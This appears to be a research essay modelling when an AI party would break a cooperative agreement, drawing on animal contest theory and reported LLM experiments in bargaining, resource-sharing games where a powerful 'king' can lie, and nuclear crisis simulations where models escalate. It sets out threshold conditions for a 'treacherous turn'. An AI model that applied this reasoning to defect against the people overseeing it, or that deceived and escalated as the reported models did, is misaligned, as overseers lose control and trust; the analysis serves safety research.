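Suppose a party can keep an agreement or break it. Keeping it yields *C*. Breaking it gains *G* if the attempt succeeds, which happens with probability *p*, and loses *L* if it fails. Breaking the agreement pays when

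*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > (*C* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*).

For example, if *G* is 10, *L* is 10 and *C* is 2, the threshold is 12/20, or 0.6.

A party that has a 0.22 chance of winning a conflict but believes its chance is 0.77 breaks the agreement expecting to gain 5.4, and on average loses 5.6. Keeping the agreement would have earned it 2. The two probabilities are Gemini 3 Pro's success rate in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment and its average estimate after seeing the finished work, though success at coding is weak evidence of success in a conflict.

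Another party has a 0.8 chance of succeeding if it breaks the agreement, but believes the chance is 0.5. It keeps cooperating and earns 2, when breaking the agreement would have earned it 6 on average. It may stop cooperating if it learns its true chance.

A wrong belief harms the party holding it only if the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A party that believes the chance is 0.55 when it is really 0.05 still makes the right choice. A wrong choice lowers the party's expected payoff by (*G* + *L*) times the distance between the true chance and the threshold, so a party that breaks the agreement at a true chance of 0.59 gives up only 0.2.

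Larger penalties make overconfidence less likely to break an agreement. If *L* rises to 190, the threshold rises to 0.96, and a party whose estimate is 0.77 keeps the agreement. This works only if the party takes the penalty into account, and the models Wang and colleagues tested mostly failed to do so when penalties were high.

If a party also values cooperation for itself, we can add that value, *V*, to the benefit of keeping the agreement. The threshold becomes (*C* + *V* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*). With the original numbers, the threshold exceeds 1 when *V* is above 8, so no estimate of strength, however inflated, makes breaking the agreement worthwhile. A *V* of 3 raises the threshold only to 0.75, so the party whose estimate is 0.77 still breaks the agreement. An AI that cares somewhat about cooperation might therefore still need to judge its strength correctly to keep the agreement.

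### Early, late and accidental breaks

Suppose a party's true chance of success rises gradually as it gains skill and access. If it always overrates its chance by 0.2, it breaks the agreement when the true chance passes 0.4, where it should expect to lose 2. If it always underrates its chance by 0.2, it waits until the true chance passes 0.8.

An overconfident party acts sooner but will probably fail. Its failure may warn others, although the attempt can still do a lot of damage. An underconfident party keeps the peace for longer, but it will probably succeed when it finally acts. Strong models' low estimates of their general capability are therefore only limited reassurance, especially as accurate information could suddenly correct those estimates.

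Random errors also matter because a party may reconsider many times whether to break an agreement. Suppose it is too weak to gain by doing so, but each time it judges its chances, there is a 2% probability that it overestimates them enough to conclude that it would gain. Over 100 independent judgements, the probability of at least one such error is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A party whose estimates are right on average could still break the agreement because of one high estimate. Judgements by the same model would probably share many of their errors, which would make the figure lower.

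### What animals need to know in a contest

Biologists have studied a similar decision since the 1970s. *So we all choose our own assessment rules?* (Parker, 2019) restates a rule that Parker first proposed in 1974. Let *V* now stand for a resource's value to an animal, and *c* for the rate at which the animal incurs losses by fighting. *V*/*c* is then how long the animal could fight before its losses equalled the resource's value, and the animal with the lower ratio should withdraw. Fighting ability, which biologists call resource holding potential, affects how quickly the losses build up.

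Suppose a carcass is worth 10 to each of two animals, and each minute of fighting the stronger one loses 1 and the weaker one loses 2. The ratio of value to loss per minute is 10 for the stronger animal and 5 for the weaker, so the weaker one should leave. But if the weaker animal is starving and the carcass is worth 30 to it, its ratio is 15, and the stronger one should leave. An AI that correctly judged itself stronger than its opponents could still make a serious mistake by underestimating how much the stakes mattered to them.

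Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap (2014), in *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests*, describe two errors that correspond to those of the parties in the illustration. An animal may persist in a fight it can't win and suffer for it, or it may withdraw too early and lose a resource it could have had.

Learning about the particular opponent reduces both errors. In Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar's 1983 model, animals learn about each other's strength as they fight, and each gives up once it is sure enough that it is weaker. Such work led biologists to expect that most animals compare themselves with their rivals. But a 2009 review by Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood found ways of assessing strength that the theory hadn't predicted. *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* (Arnott, 2019) reports that not all animals can assess a rival, and *Further mismeasures of animal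 contests* (2019) adds that the same individual may use different methods at different times.

Animals may not assess a rival because doing so can take a lot of effort. In Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap's model, every animal is either weak or strong and knows which it is. It also knows how common each type is, and it can put effort into learning more about its opponent. If it makes no effort, an animal in a population that is 70% weak mistakes a strong opponent for a weak one 70% of the time. Enough effort to halve its errors reduces this to 35%. But some ways of learning, such as a tug of war, also inform the opponent, so a weak animal may reveal that it is weak.

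A language model that knew a lot about people in general but little about its particular opponents would be like the animal that hasn't assessed its opponent. Its estimate of its relative strength might be reasonable against typical opponents but badly wrong against these.

### When overconfidence pays

In some contests, overrating one's strength is an advantage. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, model two individuals who want a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that one gets it for free. If both claim it, both pay a cost *c* and the stronger one wins. Each claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger, but it sees its rival's strength with some error and may be biased about its own. Its average payoff is

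*p*<sub>W</sub>(*r* − *c*) − *p*<sub>L</sub>*c* + *p*<sub>O</sub>*r*,

where the three probabilities are those of winning a fight, losing one and taking the resource unopposed.

When errors about rivals follow a normal distribution, the population evolves towards overconfidence if *r*/*c* is above about 0.7 and towards underconfidence if it is below. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at that threshold. In a simpler version of the model, where all errors are the same size, overconfidence is the only stable outcome when *r*/*c* is above 1.5, but accurate individuals can persist under some conditions when it is lower. In both versions, the best amount of bias grows with uncertainty about rivals.

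Overconfident individuals do well because they take resources that stronger but more cautious rivals leave unclaimed, and because they don't walk away from fights they would win. This is consistent with the threshold calculation, in which a false belief can never help, because Johnson and Fowler's individuals consider only whether they are stronger, and don't weigh the prize against what they would lose by fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 10, fighting means losing 2 whatever the outcome, and the rival is certain to fight. An individual with a 40% chance of winning would gain 2 on average by claiming the prize (0.4 × 10 − 2), but would leave if it accurately judged itself to be weaker. Overconfidence makes up for this crude rule, so a party that weighed the stakes correctly would not need it.

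Johnson and Fowler argue that the same pressure operates wherever strategies spread by learning or imitation. If so, an AI trained on contests in which failure did little harm could learn to overrate itself because doing so was rewarded, and then keep overrating itself in a contest in which failure was disastrous. This could happen without anyone intending it, but we can't tell from their model whether current training has this effect.

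### Cooperating conditionally without self-knowledge

Cooperation that depends on power doesn't strictly require a party to know its own abilities. The party could instead rely on visible cues, past results or information from others.

Some animals may judge only their rival's strength. *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate* lists this "opponent-only assessment" alongside strategies that use an animal's own condition. An AI could follow a similar rule, without assessing its own skills, by giving way to any party whose computing power exceeded a fixed threshold. The rule would go wrong if the AI became much stronger and the threshold stayed the same.

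Fawcett and Mowles (2013), in *Assessments of fighting ability need not be cognitively complex*, argue that very simple mechanisms can make an animal respond to its own fighting ability or its opponent's. For example, an animal that fights until it is exhausted will persist longer when it is fit, even if it has no belief about its fitness.

According to *Resource Holding Potential* (2017), an encyclopedia entry, many animals use ritual displays and the early stages of a fight to assess each other, which reduces injuries. But a party that relies on displays can be bluffed. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) modeled competition for resources and found that bluffing tends to reach a higher level than overconfidence but is less able to survive punishment.

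Trial and error is another substitute. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* suggests that young animals do best to fight hard at first, then become less aggressive as they learn how strong they are. In that study, pigs facing an opponent that had won its first contest were more likely to reduce their aggression if they had lost their own first contest than if they had won it.

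More fighting experience doesn't always improve judgement. Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, put 316 pigs through two contests each and gave some of them intense fights in between. In the second contest, pairs of unequal strength were the most likely to settle the contest without fighting, but the extra fights made no difference to this. Defeats can also make animals too cautious. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* simulated animals that applied what they had learned in their group to new opponents of equal strength. Low-ranking animals showed especially strong loser effects, meaning that past defeats made them less willing to fight these opponents.

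An AI could learn its strength by trial and error only if it survived its failures, recognised them as failures and learned from them. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, GPT 4.1 barely changed its estimates after repeated losses. Small contests may also be a poor guide to large ones.

A model can avoid most of these difficulties if others tell it how strong it is. The models in Yin and colleagues' study reported their accuracy correctly once they had the figures, and a user, a developer or another AI could give a model similar information. The model would then depend on that source's accuracy and honesty instead of its own judgement.

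So power-conditional cooperation requires only a signal that rises and falls with relative power, and a model that did badly on every test of self-knowledge could still get that signal from another source. Poor self-knowledge makes mistakes more likely, but it doesn't rule out a treacherous turn.

### Bargaining between unequal parties

It is easier to test whether language models change their behaviour with their bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, with the same model playing buyer and seller. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. They varied each side's power through the prompt, by changing its alternatives to a deal and the time pressure it faced. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars when the models also had information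 about the house and its neighbourhood.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

No model got a higher price as a strong seller than as a weak one, and o4-mini got $8,700 less. Among buyers, only GPT-4.1-mini did better when strong. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignored their leverage. However, their key to the scenarios, read literally, puts the strong side under high time pressure, which would offset its better alternatives. This may be a labelling mistake. The models were also small, so the result may not apply to more capable models.

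Differences in the models' own ability had a clearer effect. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), a study of frontier models in negotiation games, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned noticeably more than other models when it proposed how to split a sum, particularly against GPT-4.1 mini.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage with real goods. Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one market, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another.

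The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic asked people, not the agents, but the findings still suggest that a party that loses a little in every deal may never learn from its results that it is the weaker one.

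### Sharing a resource with a boss or a king

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one player real power over the others. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they took money from the pool, and what remained doubled, up to a limit of $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed. A player earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind.

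In the equal version, each player could take up to $30. In another version, a "boss" with the same limit moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also moved last but could take everything that was left. In the final version, the king also told the others how much was in the pool, and could lie. Borah ran each version five times per model. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the 11 models.

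| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who reports the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The king had good reason to keep the agreement even though it was certain to succeed in breaking it, because a king that emptied the pool usually hurt itself. Taking all $120 in the first round would earn it $40. If all four players took $15 per round instead, the pool would refill each time and each player would earn $20 per round (15/3 + 60/4), or $240 over the game. When GPT-4o-mini played with a king, the four players together earned an average of $42, compared with $1,032 when the players were equals.

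Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this well, because in a separate test all six models chose the sustainable strategy over immediate gain at least 92% of the time. Having power seems to have changed how the models used what they knew, though five runs per version is a small sample.

The more successful kings, in the runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, took little until the last round and then took a large share. There was then no future income to protect, and each extra $3 gained the king $1 while costing it 75 cents of its share of what remained. The king's power stayed the same throughout, but the value of continuing to cooperate, *C* in the threshold formula, changed.

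### Conflict between rival states

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear states through 21 simulated crises. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces than the other. Each turn, the models assessed the situation and their own abilities as strategists, predicted their opponent's next move, and chose an action.

Contest theory predicts that a side which knows it is losing will withdraw. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none of them used any in the tournament. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

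Recognising a weakness in their own judgement didn't necessarily restrain the models either. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. In another, Gemini cited its 95% nuclear superiority, perhaps correctly, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2, facing defeat, instead chose a large nuclear campaign that turn, and the game's rule for random accidents escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

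Models also attack when neither side is stronger. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing. Attacking a peaceful opponent gave a player the best outcome, and being attacked while doing nothing gave the worst. With two players and no known end, 65% of games ended in war, nearly always in the first round. When the players knew there would be exactly ten rounds, all games ended in war. Letting players exchange public messages reduced the share of games that ended in war to 42.5%. Some of the models explained their attacks as precautions, so a model may stop cooperating out of fear as well as confidence. Chupilkin leaves games with shifting power for future work.

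*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found almost no relationship between capability and cooperation in eight models (a correlation of 0.16), although o3 did far worse than the smaller o3-mini. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. These results suggest that training shapes cooperation more than capability does. But a model's general capability isn't its power within a game, so these comparisons don't directly test whether a model's cooperation depends on its power.

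### Separating belief from strength

None of the experiments with unequal players varied a model's belief about its own strength while keeping its actual strength the same. Borah and Shah and colleagues described the players' power in the prompt, so belief and power changed together. Payne recorded the models' self-assessments but didn't manipulate them. In *Project Deal*, the agents differed in actual ability, but Anthropic didn't test what they believed about it.

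A simple experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give a model an agreement with the payoffs from the illustration, where the threshold is 0.6, and set its true chance of success at 0.4 or 0.8. In each case, they would tell the model that the chance was 0.4 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half, then ask for its own estimate to check that it believed them. If the model broke the agreement mainly when it believed its chance was 0.8, whatever the true chance, its cooperation in the game would depend on believed power. If it kept the agreement in all four conditions, it might value cooperation, or it might be ignoring its leverage, as the house sellers seem to have done. Raising the gain from breaking the agreement could help distinguish these two explanations.

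A harder version would have the model judge its chances against a real opponent from its own record, without being given a figure. This would show whether models' errors in judging their success at coding or trivia carry over to contests, where the opponent is also trying to win.
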